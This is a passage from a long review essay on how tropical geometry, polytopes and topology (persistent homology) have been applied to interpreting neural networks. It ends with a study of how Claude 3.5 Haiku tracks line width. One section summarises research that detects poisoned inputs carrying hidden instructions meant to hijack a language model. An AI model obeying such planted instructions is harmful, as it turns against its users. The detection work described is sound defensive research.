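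Tropical geometry also describes decision boundaries. Suppose the tent network labels an input "cat" when f(x) is above 1/2, so the label changes at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. By the theorem, these points are among the bends of a single tropical polynomial, formed by adding 1/2 to the second maximum and taking the larger of the result and the first maximum. It simplifies to max(0.5, x, 2x − 1.5), which bends at exactly 0.5 and 1.5. A bigger network's polynomial may also bend where the label doesn't change.

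### How many layers does a network need?

The framework's best results are about depth. One hidden layer can find the larger of two numbers, since max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y). A network can find the largest of eight numbers by comparing them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, with one hidden layer for each of the three rounds. For n numbers, this method uses log₂ n hidden layers, rounded up. The maximum matters because every continuous piecewise linear function of d inputs is a sum of maxima of d + 1 linear functions, some with a minus sign. In 2021 Christoph Hertrich and colleagues conjectured that no network could compute the maximum with fewer hidden layers, however wide they were.

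Haase, Hertrich and Loho (2023), in *Lower Bounds on the Depth of Integral ReLU Neural Networks*, proved the conjecture for networks with whole-number weights, using polytopes whose corners have whole-number coordinates. But Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, showed that it is false in general. A network with two hidden layers can find the largest of five numbers, while the tournament needs three. Their network adds and subtracts nine simpler functions and halves the result. Whichever input is largest, eight of the nine cancel and the remaining one equals twice the maximum.

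Two papers quickly answered the rest of the question. In July 2026, *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) used a computer search to show that two hidden layers can compute the largest of twelve numbers. In October, *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) proved that two hidden layers can exactly reproduce any ReLU network, however deep. One hidden layer is not enough, because it cannot compute the largest of three numbers.

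Polytopes were central to this work. The polytope for the maximum of n numbers is a simplex, which generalizes the triangle and tetrahedron. Brunck and colleagues showed how to build it by adding and subtracting pyramids with parallelepiped bases. A network with two hidden layers can represent each pyramid. They gave two proofs, and the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 proposed key constructions for one of them and wrote a computer-checked version.

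The result for whole-number weights still stands, because the new networks rely on fractional weights. Clearing the fractions makes them compute a large multiple of the maximum instead of the maximum itself. This makes no difference to a classifier, which only compares outputs, so for classifiers the whole-number condition is mild, as Zhang and colleagues called it. But the condition raises the number of layers needed to compute the maximum exactly from two to log₂ n.

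The theorem doesn't mean that engineers should build shallow networks, because depth beyond two hidden layers saves units even though it doesn't make new functions possible. *Two hidden layers suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) simplifies the construction and gives a formula for its size. For the maximum of ten numbers, the formula gives 56 units in the first hidden layer and about 1.25 trillion in the second, while a four-layer tournament needs about 30 units in total. Smaller two-layer networks may exist, but *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (Safran, 2026) proves that with any fixed number of layers, the size must grow faster than linearly in n.

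### Smaller networks and new ones

Fotopoulos, Maragos and Misiakos (2024), in *TropNNC*, used tropical geometry to shrink trained networks. In the polytope picture, each unit in a hidden layer contributes a line segment, and the layer's polytopes are sums of these segments. For inputs of length at most r, they proved that two tropical polynomials satisfy

largest difference in value ≤ √(r² + 1) × distance between their polytopes.

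Their method therefore looks for a polytope with fewer segments that lies close to the original. It groups similar units and replaces each group with one unit, averaging the input weights and adding up the output weights. Suppose two units both compute ReLU(x) with an output weight of 1, so together they contribute 2 ReLU(x). Adding the output weights preserves this total, whereas an earlier tropical method averaged them too, which would leave only ReLU(x).

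Fotopoulos and colleagues tested the method without retraining. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, an image classifier called VGG scored 93.6% with 14.7 million parameters. After their method cut it to 3.61 million parameters, it still scored 93.0%. A rival method called CUP, which also groups similar units, scored 16.0% at the same size. The advantage was smaller on ResNet18, a network for the larger ImageNet collection, where removing about 16% of the parameters lowered accuracy from 69.8% to 59.2%. The method roughly matched ThiNet, an older technique that, unlike the tropical method, needs sample data. Fotopoulos and colleagues say that theirs is not the best method available. They also note that others had already merged units in a similar way without tropical geometry, so the geometry mainly adds a guarantee on the error.

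Other researchers build tropical arithmetic into new networks. Many classical algorithms, such as those for finding the shortest route on a map, use only additions and comparisons, and *Tropical Attention* (2025) introduced an attention layer designed for the problems these algorithms solve. A network designed around maxima may be easier to interpret, but interpreting it would not explain the networks people already use.

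### The polytope lens

The main attempt to use linear regions for interpretability is *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022). The paper starts from a weakness in the idea that features are directions in activation space. If direction alone carried the meaning, scaling up an activation should only make the feature stronger. But scaling up the activations for a photograph of a cougar made the image classifier InceptionV1 classify it as a cheetah. The scaled-up activations switch different units on and off in later layers, and so pass through different linear regions.

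Black and colleagues label each region with a code that records which units are on. In the tent network, the input 0.5 turns on only the first unit and has the code 100, while 1.5 has the code 110. To measure how densely boundaries are packed between two activations, they count the digits that differ between their codes and divide by the distance between the activations. They then test three predictions.

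The first was that small groups of neighbouring regions would each have a single meaning, even where a direction has several. They grouped activations from InceptionV1 and from GPT-2 small, an early language model, and most groups had one recognisable theme, such as a kind of animal or strings of DNA letters. Grouping by code alone also worked. But most of the directions found by a standard method also had a single meaning, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer regions. In addition, GPT-2 uses smooth units instead of ReLU, so its codes do not mark true linear regions.

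The second prediction was that boundaries would be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The trained image network showed this difference, which was small but far too consistent to be chance, and which grew in later layers. An untrained network did not show it. Many claims about brain waves lacked this kind of control.

The third prediction was partly wrong. Black and colleagues expected the network's answer to change where a growing activation crossed many boundaries. They found a dense shell of boundaries between the activation and the origin, but the answer often changed much further out, where there were few boundaries. They said they were not sure whether the benefits of the polytope view outweigh its drawbacks.

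Four years later, *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still notes that counting regions "does not by itself yield interpretability". Instead, it links each region to a concept and follows how concepts move from one region to another. This approach keeps the geometry of regions but drops the counting that tropical geometry is best at.

### Are the regions mostly noise?

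The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob attacked this whole line of work in *On polytopes*, a blog post he calls "slightly ranty". Suppose someone approximates the curve y = sin(x) by joining randomly chosen points on it with straight lines. The lengths of those lines would reveal almost nothing about the sine function. Vaintrob thinks individual linear regions reveal similarly little about a neural network, because training has to get the network's overall shape right, but exactly where each piece begins and ends doesn't matter much.

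The number of regions is a second problem. A single layer that applies ReLU separately to each of d inputs has 2ᵈ regions, one for each pattern of positive and negative signs. With 300 inputs, that is about 10⁹⁰ regions. Listing all the regions of a realistic network is therefore impossible, but the measurements in the polytope lens need only the codes of the activations under study.

Vaintrob accepts that averages over many regions contain information, but believes they mostly measure curvature. This is supported by the fact that a straight piece of length h misses a curve with second derivative c by up to about ch²/8. With four times the curvature, the pieces must be half as long to keep the same accuracy, so twice as many are needed. Boundary density would then be an indirect measure of how sharply the network's output bends. That would explain the second prediction of the polytope lens,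 because a classifier's output has to change between classes and can stay nearly flat within one.

The same explanation covers a result by Humayun and colleagues, who found that the boundaries between linear regions are dense around the training examples early in training and around the borders between classes later. Vaintrob compares the network to a trampoline with small magnets glued to it, some pulled up and some down. At first each magnet makes its own dent, and later whole areas settle into plateaus with steep edges. Curvature could also explain why a method based on region statistics can detect toxic text in a language model, though Vaintrob is less sure of that case. One could test the idea by repeating the class comparison on a network with smooth units, which has curvature but no linear regions. If curvature separates the classes just as well there, the regions add nothing to the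 explanation.

Vaintrob is harshest about tropical geometry, calling its use here "a total type mismatch". Tropical geometry was made for studying polynomials at extreme values, and a ReLU network isn't derived from a polynomial. It is a good match for linear programming, the problem of finding the best solution under linear constraints. In 2018 Xavier Allamigeon, Pascal Benchimol, Stéphane Gaubert and Michael Joswig studied algorithms that follow a smooth curve through the set of allowed solutions. They constructed problems with enormous coefficients, for which the curve becomes a chain of straight pieces on a logarithmic scale, and they could count the pieces. With 2r variables and 3r + 1 constraints, these problems take the algorithms on the order of 2ʳ steps. The result settled a question about a widely used class of algorithms, though it did not speed up linear programming.

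Still, the mismatch argument would also rule out a use of tropical geometry that succeeded. Brunck and colleagues settled the depth question with the same polytopes, and their proof holds whether or not a polynomial lies behind the network. Tropical geometry also lets us write a network as the difference between two functions that bend only upwards, which are much easier to analyse, but this split isn't unique. Adding max(0, x − 5) to both parts of the tent function gives each part a new bend at 5, although the tent has none there. Anyone who wants to interpret the parts therefore needs a reason to prefer one split, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

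An expert may have to spend years on tropical geometry before anyone knows whether it can explain real networks. This is another defence of the framework, but it applies equally to every other framework that experts could work on instead.

### Networks without ReLU units

The theory also covers some relatives of ReLU, such as the absolute value, but Zhang and colleagues state that it does not apply to smooth units such as the hyperbolic tangent. A network of smooth units generally has no linear regions. Most current language models use smooth units, often variants of GELU, whose graph looks like that of ReLU with a rounded corner.

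Fotopoulos and colleagues approximate GELU with ReLU. The two functions' outputs never differ by more than about 0.17, so replacing one with the other changes a layer's result by at most 0.17 times the sum of the absolute values of its output weights. For 4,000 units with output weights of 0.05, that limit is 34, which may be larger than the result itself. The true error is usually much smaller, because the errors partly cancel and most units' inputs are not near ReLU's corner at zero, but a limit this large is too weak a guarantee to be useful.

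Attention layers pose a different problem because they weight words with the softmax function, which divides exponentials by their sum. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) explains that this division long complicated tropical analysis. If a layer attended only to the word with the highest score, it would be taking a maximum, and the inputs would again divide into regions according to which word scored highest. Real attention often spreads its weight over several words, and researchers then need to measure how closely the tropical description fits each model.

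### Applying the seven signs

The assumptions of tropical geometry fit ReLU networks almost perfectly, but they fit current language models only roughly because engineers have moved on to other activation functions. This is an unusual position for a borrowed framework. Every weight in these networks is known, whereas Zeeman never had an equation for the dog whose aggression he modelled with catastrophe theory.

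Whether the theorem is necessary depends on the question. Researchers studying depth used the polytopes from the conjecture through to its refutation. *Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis* (2026), which uses the framework to design stable control systems, argues that the framework is more than a change in notation because it greatly simplifies the description of stacked layers. The polytope lens, however, relies only on ReLU networks being piecewise linear, which people knew without tropical geometry, so interpretability researchers can use the lens without learning the subject.

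Black and colleagues made novel predictions, and one partly failed, which shows that they took a risk. But they predicted only the direction of each effect, not its size, so curvature can explain the successful results equally well. Their comparison with an untrained network is a proper null test, and the boundary density passed it.

The case for using tropical geometry in interpretability is weakest when it is compared with simpler methods. Directions had meanings about as clean as those of regions, and curvature may account for the rest. The same comparison favors tropical geometry more in compression, where the tropical method clearly beat CUP, though merging units doesn't require the theory.

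Measuring the code of a single activation takes one run of the network, even for a large model. Listing all the regions is infeasible beyond toy examples, so any explanation that depends on knowing all of them will not scale.

Researchers who use the framework are candid about its limits. Zhang and colleagues said that their count of regions did not improve on earlier ones, and Black and colleagues published the prediction that turned out to be wrong. People deciding whether to learn tropical geometry can therefore trust the literature fairly well. At present, it gives them reason to learn the subject if they want to study which functions a network can compute, but not if they want to find out what a particular network has learned.

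## What has topology shown about the inside of neural networks?

Topology studies the features of a shape that survive stretching and bending, such as how many pieces and holes it has. Its best result in brain science is that the joint activity of certain cells in rats traces the surface of a doughnut, as theorists had predicted. Researchers have since applied the same method to language models and found consistent differences, for example between normal and malicious inputs. But in most of these studies, either a simpler measurement found much the same difference or nobody tried one.

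### Counting holes in a cloud of points

A researcher who runs 1,000 inputs through a network gets 1,000 separate points in activation space, and separate points have no holes. Persistent homology builds a shape from them by joining nearby points. The usual version draws a line between any two points no more than a distance ε apart, and fills in any group of three or more points once all its pairs are joined. The researcher raises ε from zero and records when each piece, loop or hollow appears and disappears.

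The four corners of a square with sides of length 1 are four separate pieces while ε is below 1. At ε = 1 the sides appear, joining the corners into one piece and creating a loop. At ε = √2, or about 1.41, the diagonals appear. Every pair of corners is now joined by a line, so the figure fills in and the loop vanishes.

| Feature | Appears at | Disappears at |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the four pieces | 0 | 1 |
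| The remaining piece | 0 | never |
| The loop | 1 | 1.41 |

Mathematicians draw each lifetime as a bar and call the collection a barcode. They usually treat long bars as real features and short ones as noise. Points spread evenly over a torus, the surface of a doughnut, give one long bar for the single connected piece, two for the loops around the hole and around the tube, and one for the hollow inside.

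A count of holes ignores distances and angles, so a circle and a long thin ellipse have the same count. The barcode adds some information about distance but none about direction, so rotating the whole cloud leaves it unchanged. Most interpretability methods, however, depend on an activation's direction.

Small errors in every point's position change the barcode only slightly, but a single stray point can remove a loop. A fifth point at the centre of the square is 0.71 from each corner, so it is already connected to all four corners when the sides appear at ε = 1. Each side then completes a filled triangle, and no loop ever forms.

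The amount of computation also rises quickly with the number of points. A thousand points have about 500,000 pairs, 166 million groups of three and 41 billion groups of four, which matter for finding hollows. Good software avoids much of this work, but researchers still usually reduce the number of points first.

### The torus in the rat's brain

A grid cell is a neuron that fires when an animal is at any of many places arranged in a hexagonal pattern across the floor. Cells in the same group, called a module, have the same pattern shifted by different amounts. When the animal moves by one full repeat of the pattern, the whole module returns to its earlier state. This happens in two independent directions, so the module's states form a torus, the surface made by joining the opposite edges of a patch of floor. Theorists had proposed that connections between the cells keep the activity on this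 surface whatever the animal senses.

In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) tested this with probes that record hundreds of cells at once. They found six modules in three rats. They smoothed each cell's firing over time, kept the 15,000 most active moments, and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to describe each moment with six numbers. They then chose 1,200 representative points and replaced ordinary distance with a measure based on each point's nearest neighbours.

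All six modules gave the barcode of a torus while the rats looked for food in an open box. The long bars outlasted every bar from 1,000 shuffled versions of the data, which the team made by shifting each cell's firing in time by a random amount. The team put the shuffled data through the same preprocessing, so a torus created by the preprocessing should have appeared there too. This control resembles the surrogate data that researchers used to expose false claims of chaos.

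Sleep was a harder test because the cells' inputs alone could produce a torus in a moving rat, but only the theory of connected cells predicted that the same torus would persist in sleep. It appeared in five of the six modules during dreaming (REM) sleep and in four during deep sleep. In one of the cases where it was missing, it reappeared when the team analysed only the cells that fire in bursts. In five modules, position on the torus also predicted a cell's firing in the open box better than the rat's actual position did.

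Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, reanalysed the recordings and scored each barcode from 0 to 1 for its similarity to an ideal torus. Some modules resembled a torus only weakly. In one module, the score for loops fell from 0.75 to about 0.25 when the analysis included cells that also respond to head direction. Di Sarra and colleagues also simulated grid cells with no connections between them, which produced a good torus once their firing rose and fell with brain rhythms. A torus is therefore weak evidence for connections between the cells unless it comes with something like the sleep test. The torus itself has further support, because *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports it in mice that ran on a wheel with their heads fixed in place.

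### Do layers remove holes?

The best-known study of artificial networks treats each layer as a step in simplifying the shape of the data. Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of deep neural networks*, ran more than 10,000 experiments on networks that sort data into classes almost perfectly. In one experiment, one class was five separate disks inside a square and the other was the rest of the square. As the points passed through the layers, the five disks merged into one piece.

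ReLU networks simplified the data faster than networks using the smooth hyperbolic tangent. Naitzat and colleagues explain that ReLU can collapse a complicated part of the data to a single point by setting it to zero. The hyperbolic tangent never gives two different inputs the same output, except through rounding by the computer.

A network that classifies almost perfectly has to gather each class somewhere, so it is not surprising that each class ends up in one piece. The account of what happens layer by layer is more interesting, but it has not held up as well. One difficulty is that squashing a shape can hide a hole without filling it. If a layer flattens the square above into a rectangle 1 long and 0.2 wide, the loop lasts only from ε = 1 to 1.02, and most people would dismiss such a short bar as noise.

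*A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (2025) reproduced the rapid fall in the number of holes but concluded that early layers mostly twist the data so that holes seem to vanish, while the true topology changes much more gradually. A survey, *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023), reports that later experiments by Wheeler and colleagues also contradicted the original observations. Those observations came from simulated data and simplified versions of real data such as handwritten digits, as *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes, so they are weak evidence about language models.

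### What counts as a point in a language model?

For language models, researchers first have to decide what each point represents. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) compared normal inputs with poisoned ones, which contained hidden instructions meant to hijack the model. Each point was one input, represented by the activations at its last word in a given layer. For six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the team drew 64 samples of 4,096 normal inputs and 64 of 4,096 poisoned inputs, and summarised each sample's barcode in 41 numbers. The poisoned inputs were more spread out and usually formed fewer loops. A simple classifier using these numbers told the two kinds of sample apart perfectly.

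That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the classifier judged inputs in batches of thousands, all of one kind, and averaging over that many makes even a small difference obvious. In the model the team describes in most detail, a linear classifier that judged single inputs from their raw activations was right 99.5% of the time in the first layer tested and 100% in the other four. Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang (2026), in *Topological Attribution Distance (TAD)*, object that the barcode method needs batches of similar inputs and so cannot explain a single response.

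The most informative of the 41 numbers was the average distance at which separate pieces merge. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *TIPS* that these merging distances are exactly the lengths of the links in the shortest network that connects all the points. In the square, three sides connect the corners, and three pieces disappear at ε = 1. The average is therefore an ordinary measure of how far apart neighbouring points are. It rose for poisoned inputs in all six models. The number of loops, which does require topology, showed no consistent trend across the layers of the largest model. Fay and colleagues argue that loops still matter because their statistics correlate strongly with the merging distances, but that correlation is also a reason to use only the simpler measure.

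Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, did compare barcodes with simpler measures. They further trained four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on helpful answers, harmless answers or both, and tracked the activations for a fixed set of prompts. The barcodes changed most in the first few dozen training steps, as did the centre of the activation cloud, its variance and the average distance between its points. These simpler measures then settled while the barcodes kept changing, which Malhotra and colleagues take as evidence that topology adds something. It may, but a barcode full of accidental loops might also keep changing whenever the points move a little. A comparison with a slowly drifting random cloud would help to decide between these explanations.

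They also report that the three kinds of training can be told apart by the end. That finding comes from one run of each kind, so the differences could be due to luck rather than the training data. When they repeated the early part of training three times in each of three models, they could not tell the kinds of training apart (p-values from 0.92 to 0.998).

Jiang and colleagues instead treated each word of a single question as a point. They wanted to detect questions with no single right answer, such as those that leave out a necessary date. Across eight models, seven numbers from the barcode gave an average score of 78.6 out of 100, compared with 75.5 for the activations of seven well-chosen neurons. The neurons did better in three of the models. The barcode scores ranged only from 78.0 to 79.3 across models, while the neuron scores ranged from 66.5 to 83.6. This may be because the barcode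 partly reflects the length of the question, which is much the same for every model. The main experiments don't compare the barcode with length or with average distance.

The same team used barcodes to find similar questions, then used the activations for those questions to steer a model towards flagging a question as unclear. This produced acceptable responses 51% of the time, compared with 27% for another method. But the other method pushed activations in the same direction for every question, and only in seven neurons. The improvement may come from choosing examples separately for each question, and another measure of similarity might have worked just as well.

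A third kind of point is a single step of written reasoning. In *The Shape of Reasoning*, Tan, Lee and colleagues (2025) had eight models solve 180 competition mathematics problems each, and used a separate language model to turn each written step into a point. Their result therefore concerns the text, not the activations of the models that wrote it. Their 28 topological features explained 23.6% of the variation in how closely the reasoning matched expert solutions, while simpler measures of the connections between steps explained 6.4%. However, 28 random numbers would be expected to explain about 16% of the variation among 180 problems. After the standard correction for the number of features, topology still explains more than the simpler measures, but only 11.2% of the variation compared with their 3.2%.

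Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis* that more loops are associated with more correct answers. On school mathematics problems, ordinary step-by-step reasoning averaged 0.08 loops and was 67% accurate, while a method that lets lines of reasoning branch and merge averaged 0.70 loops and was 79% accurate. But before computing the barcodes, they added a code to each point marking its place in the chain or graph, so some of the extra loops may come from that code rather than from the reasoning.

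### Loops in random data

In a space with thousands of dimensions, random points are all about equally far apart. If each of 4,096 coordinates is an independent standard normal number, the distance between two points is about √(2 × 4096), or 90.5, give or take 1. Nearly all the lines therefore appear within a narrow range of ε, and many loops form by chance. Malhotra and colleagues found about 238 loops in a random point cloud with the same size and dimension as their data.

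Real activations are less extreme because their coordinates are correlated, but a few hundred points can still cover only simple shapes. Short records could not reveal complicated attractors for the same reason.

Reducing the number of dimensions first can help, as it did with the grid cells, but it adds another choice that may affect the answer. The choice of distance measure may affect it too. *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026), which extends the work on layers to another kind of network, uses one measure for synthetic data and another for real images. Tan and colleagues warn that changing the distance measure, or the way sentences are turned into points, can create or remove loops without any change in the reasoning. Researchers also have no agreed test for whether a bar is long enough to be significant. Gardner and colleagues call their own comparison with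 shuffled data a rule of thumb.

A barcode can also separate two groups without explaining the difference. Fay and colleagues, for example, did not try to work out what their loops mean. Athreya and Rosen (2025) point out in *HOLE* that summary numbers don't show which data points form a topological feature. Their tool shows this for clusters by displaying which labelled examples belong to each one as ε rises. But it ignores loops, and statisticians have long tracked clusters in the same way under the name single-linkage clustering.

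Other researchers have used topology to predict generalisation, meaning how well a network will do on new examples. One method studies the path that the weights take late in training. It takes n points on the path and adds up the lengths of the links in the shortest network that connects them. For a smooth curve this total soon stops growing as n rises, for a surface it grows as √n, and in general

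total length ∝ n^(1 − 1/D),

where D is the dimension of the path. Theorems connect a lower D with a smaller gap between a network's performance on old and new examples. *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (2024), which shares three authors with the study of poisoned inputs, tested this in practice. D failed to predict generalisation for networks that started from deliberately bad weights. The overall size of the final weights, one of the simplest measures available, correlated with the gap more strongly than D did.

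### Carlsson's case for topology

The best argument for topology is that it has found shapes people can interpret. In 2008 Gunnar Carlsson, a founder of topological data analysis, and colleagues showed that small high-contrast patches of natural photographs lie close to a Klein bottle, a closed surface with no inside or outside. One coordinate on this surface is the angle of the edge or line in the patch, and the other is how much the patch looks like an edge rather than a line. Carlsson and Rickard Brüel Gabrielsson later found a circle of edge detectors, one for each angle, in the weights of trained image networks. Designers can build such features into new networks by hand.

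Carlsson argues that adding "understood" features of this kind will help people see what happens inside networks and so control them, and expects this to matter for language models too. The circle was not much of a discovery, since edge detectors were already familiar, but the Klein bottle shows how all the detectors fit together. With language, nobody knows in advance what the coordinates should be. Studying the curved shapes that some individual concepts form is more promising than studying the activations for hundreds of unrelated prompts.

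Fay and colleagues add that researchers can compare barcodes between models of different sizes, whereas a direction or a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is specific to one model. This makes barcodes useful for checking whether two models organise information in similar ways, although average distances between points, suitably rescaled, can also be compared between models.

### How topology does on the seven signs

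A barcode can be computed for any set of points with distances between them, but interpreting a long bar as a hole in some underlying shape requires assuming that the points lie near such a shape and cover it well. Neuroscientists had a theoretical reason to expect this of grid cells, while nobody has given a comparable reason for the language model data.

The theorem was necessary for the torus because no measure of clustering can detect its two loops and hollow. In the language model studies, the most useful numbers often describe how pieces merge, which anyone can calculate without knowing topology.

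Theory predicted the torus before anyone observed it, and the tests during sleep could have proved that theory wrong. The language model studies mostly describe patterns that researchers noticed after seeing the results. For example, further training made the merging distances less even in three of Malhotra's models and more even in the fourth, and no theory had predicted either result.

Null comparisons are better here than they were in the search for chaos in brain waves. The shuffled recordings from rats are one example. Malhotra and colleagues compared the early burst with results from randomly ordered training stages, and it was stronger than chance in 11 of 12 cases. Fay and colleagues scrambled the units in a separate analysis of how activations change between layers, and the difference between normal and poisoned inputs disappeared.

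Topology's results are weakest in comparisons with simpler methods. Linear classifiers nearly matched it on poisoned inputs, average distance showed the same early burst in training, and the size of the weights predicted generalisation better. Topology did outperform a simpler method using seven neurons on unclear questions, but only on average and by three points.

The size of a model hardly affects how hard its topology is to measure, since 4,096 points from a large model are about as easy to analyse as 4,096 from a small one. The limits are the number of points and the complexity of the shape. *HalluZig* (2026), which uses changes in attention patterns to detect false statements by language models, reports better results than strong competing methods but lists the computation needed for long texts as its main limitation.

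Researchers in this area state the limits of their work fairly openly. Tan and colleagues warn against treating barcodes as faithful maps of a model's reasoning, and some of topology's own advocates published the failed test of D. Researchers are less careful in their abstracts. For example, Malhotra and colleagues write in theirs that different kinds of training produce distinguishable paths, but they leave out the repeated runs in which the paths could not be distinguished.

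## Are the shapes found in language models' activations real and useful?

Interpretability researchers usually treat features as directions, but some features seem to lie on circles, spirals and other curves. In the best-studied case, researchers found a curve along which a language model tracks the number of characters in a line. Moving the model's activations to other points on the curve changed where it broke the line. Many other reported shapes are less informative because they follow from correlations between words or appear in almost any set of points in a high-dimensional space.

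### Features as directions

Researchers call the usual assumption the linear representation hypothesis. Nelson Elhage and colleagues made the phrase popular in 2022 with their work on superposition. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 2 new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

Many of the features that networks use are directions, such as the sentiment of a film review and the latitude of a city. But GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and three other models place numbers on a spiral when they add. The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, is therefore false. No experiment could refute the weak form, that some features are directions, because it allows for features that are not.

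Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify the model, layer, feature and data, and whether the model uses the feature or researchers can merely read it from the activations. An example in their survey shows why the choice of feature matters. Researchers trained a small network to predict moves in the board game Othello, then tried to read the board from its activations with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum fitted to data. The probe told black discs from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers instead probed for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move.

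*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) calls the hypothesis "a family of claims". A feature might be a step added to the activations, a formula that reads a value from them, one term in a sum, or a whole plane. The step and the formula are easy to confuse because both are lists of numbers. Suppose that adding (1, 1) to the activations adds the feature, and that the weights (1, 1) read it, so the reading goes up by 1 + 1 = 2. If we double the scale of the first coordinate, the step becomes (2, 1), and the weights must become (½, 1) for the reading to still go up by 2. The step and the weights used to point the same way, but now they are 37 degrees apart. Parts of a language model's attention layers allow this kind of rescaling with no effect on the output, so angles measured there may have nothing to do with what the model computes.

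Storing features linearly is also easier than reading them linearly. If a network stores "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1), the directions are only 45 degrees apart, but weighted sums with weights (1, −1) and (0, 1) still read each feature perfectly. With many features, reading them this way takes more units. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) considers networks that store m features, at most k of which are present at once. The number of units needed grows roughly as k log(m/k) if the features can be read by any method, and roughly as k² log m if they can be read only by weighted sums. Doubling k therefore about doubles the number of units in the first case and quadruples it in the second.

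### Features as positions on a curve

A manifold is a smooth curve, a smooth surface or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Some researchers think networks store certain features as positions on a manifold. The days of the week are a natural candidate for a circle, because Sunday comes just before Monday, and a straight line from Monday to Sunday would put them furthest apart. On the circle, day d sits at an angle of 360d/7 degrees, and adding three days is a rotation.

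A circle is a counterexample to the claim that every feature has a single direction, but it fits the version of the linear view in which a feature can occupy a plane. The circle lies in a plane, and a probe can read its two coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle, as weighted sums of the activations.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line

Emails, legal rulings and computer code often have lines of a fixed maximum width. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues such text. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word is "aluminum", but with its space it would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which fits because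 it brings the line to only 46. Unlike a person, the model can't see how much room is left, because it receives only a list of numbered tokens (words or parts of words) without their character counts.

The team wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku put the line breaks in the right places with high probability. The team averaged an early layer's activations at each character count from 1 to 150. These 150 averages form a twisting curve, and six directions account for 95% of their variation. Yet a linear probe explains 98.5% of the variation in the count, so a good linear fit doesn't show that a model stores a quantity along a line.

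A dictionary of 10 million features, found with a relative of the sparse autoencoder, also describes the same curve. Ten of the features each respond to a range of counts, such as 35–55 or 45–65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. The two or three features nearest the current count together give the position on the curve.

A simplified calculation shows what the model gains from a curve. To know how much room is left, it has to compare the count i with the line width k. It does this in an attention head, a component that scores each earlier token against the current one with an inner product and copies information from those that score highest. If the model stored i and k as single numbers, the score would be proportional to i × k, which just keeps rising as the line gets longer. Now suppose that i and k are positions on a circle, where each character is worth an angle δ. If the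 head rotates the count forward by s characters, the score is

cos((k − i − s)δ).

This is highest when k − i = s, meaning that exactly s characters remain, whatever the width of the line.

A single circle with δ = 2 degrees fits all 150 counts, but its peak is blunt, because being off by five characters lowers the score only from 1 to 0.985. With δ = 10 degrees, the same error lowers the score to 0.64, but the circle repeats every 36 characters. Using both circles gives a sharp peak without the repetition, which is roughly why the real curve has more than two dimensions.

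Haiku has "boundary heads" that work much like this. The model stores the line width at the previous line break, and these heads rotate the curve for the count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. They therefore attend to that line break when the current line is nearly full. A random head in the same layer did not line up the two curves. One boundary head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but Haiku uses about three with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs separates all the distances that matter. After finding one such head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that there would be others, because its output was nearly a straight line and the model needed a curve.

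The last step is to compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. Late in the model, these two quantities are represented in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, this boundary ranks a place that needs a line break above a place that doesn't in 91% of pairs.

The character count comes mostly from five attention heads in the first layer. Each multiplies the number of tokens since the last line break by about four characters per token, then corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Together they explain 93% of the variation in the count, and adding six heads from the next layer raises this to 97%.

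### Interventions and illusions

To check whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions that contain it from the activations. Haiku's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. Removing the same number of random directions had no comparable effect. In a finer test on the aluminum example, they subtracted the average activation for the true count of 42 and added the average for another count. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they made the substitution only within the six directions.

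They also constructed what they call a visual illusion. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to the characters @@, which mark the start of a changed passage in records of edits to computer code. Inserting @@ into the aluminum example should disturb the count, and it did. Before the insertion, the model gave the line break a probability of 0.79. The team tried 180 pairs of characters, and most left the line break as the top prediction. The few that disrupted the prediction were mostly symbols used in code, such as >> and }}. Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention away from the previous line break also tended to lower the probability more.

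The illusion is good evidence about the heads but weaker evidence about the curve, because the team found @@ by looking at where the heads attend in other texts, which doesn't require knowing that the count is curved. Substituting one count for another gives better evidence for the geometry.

### The same curve in open models

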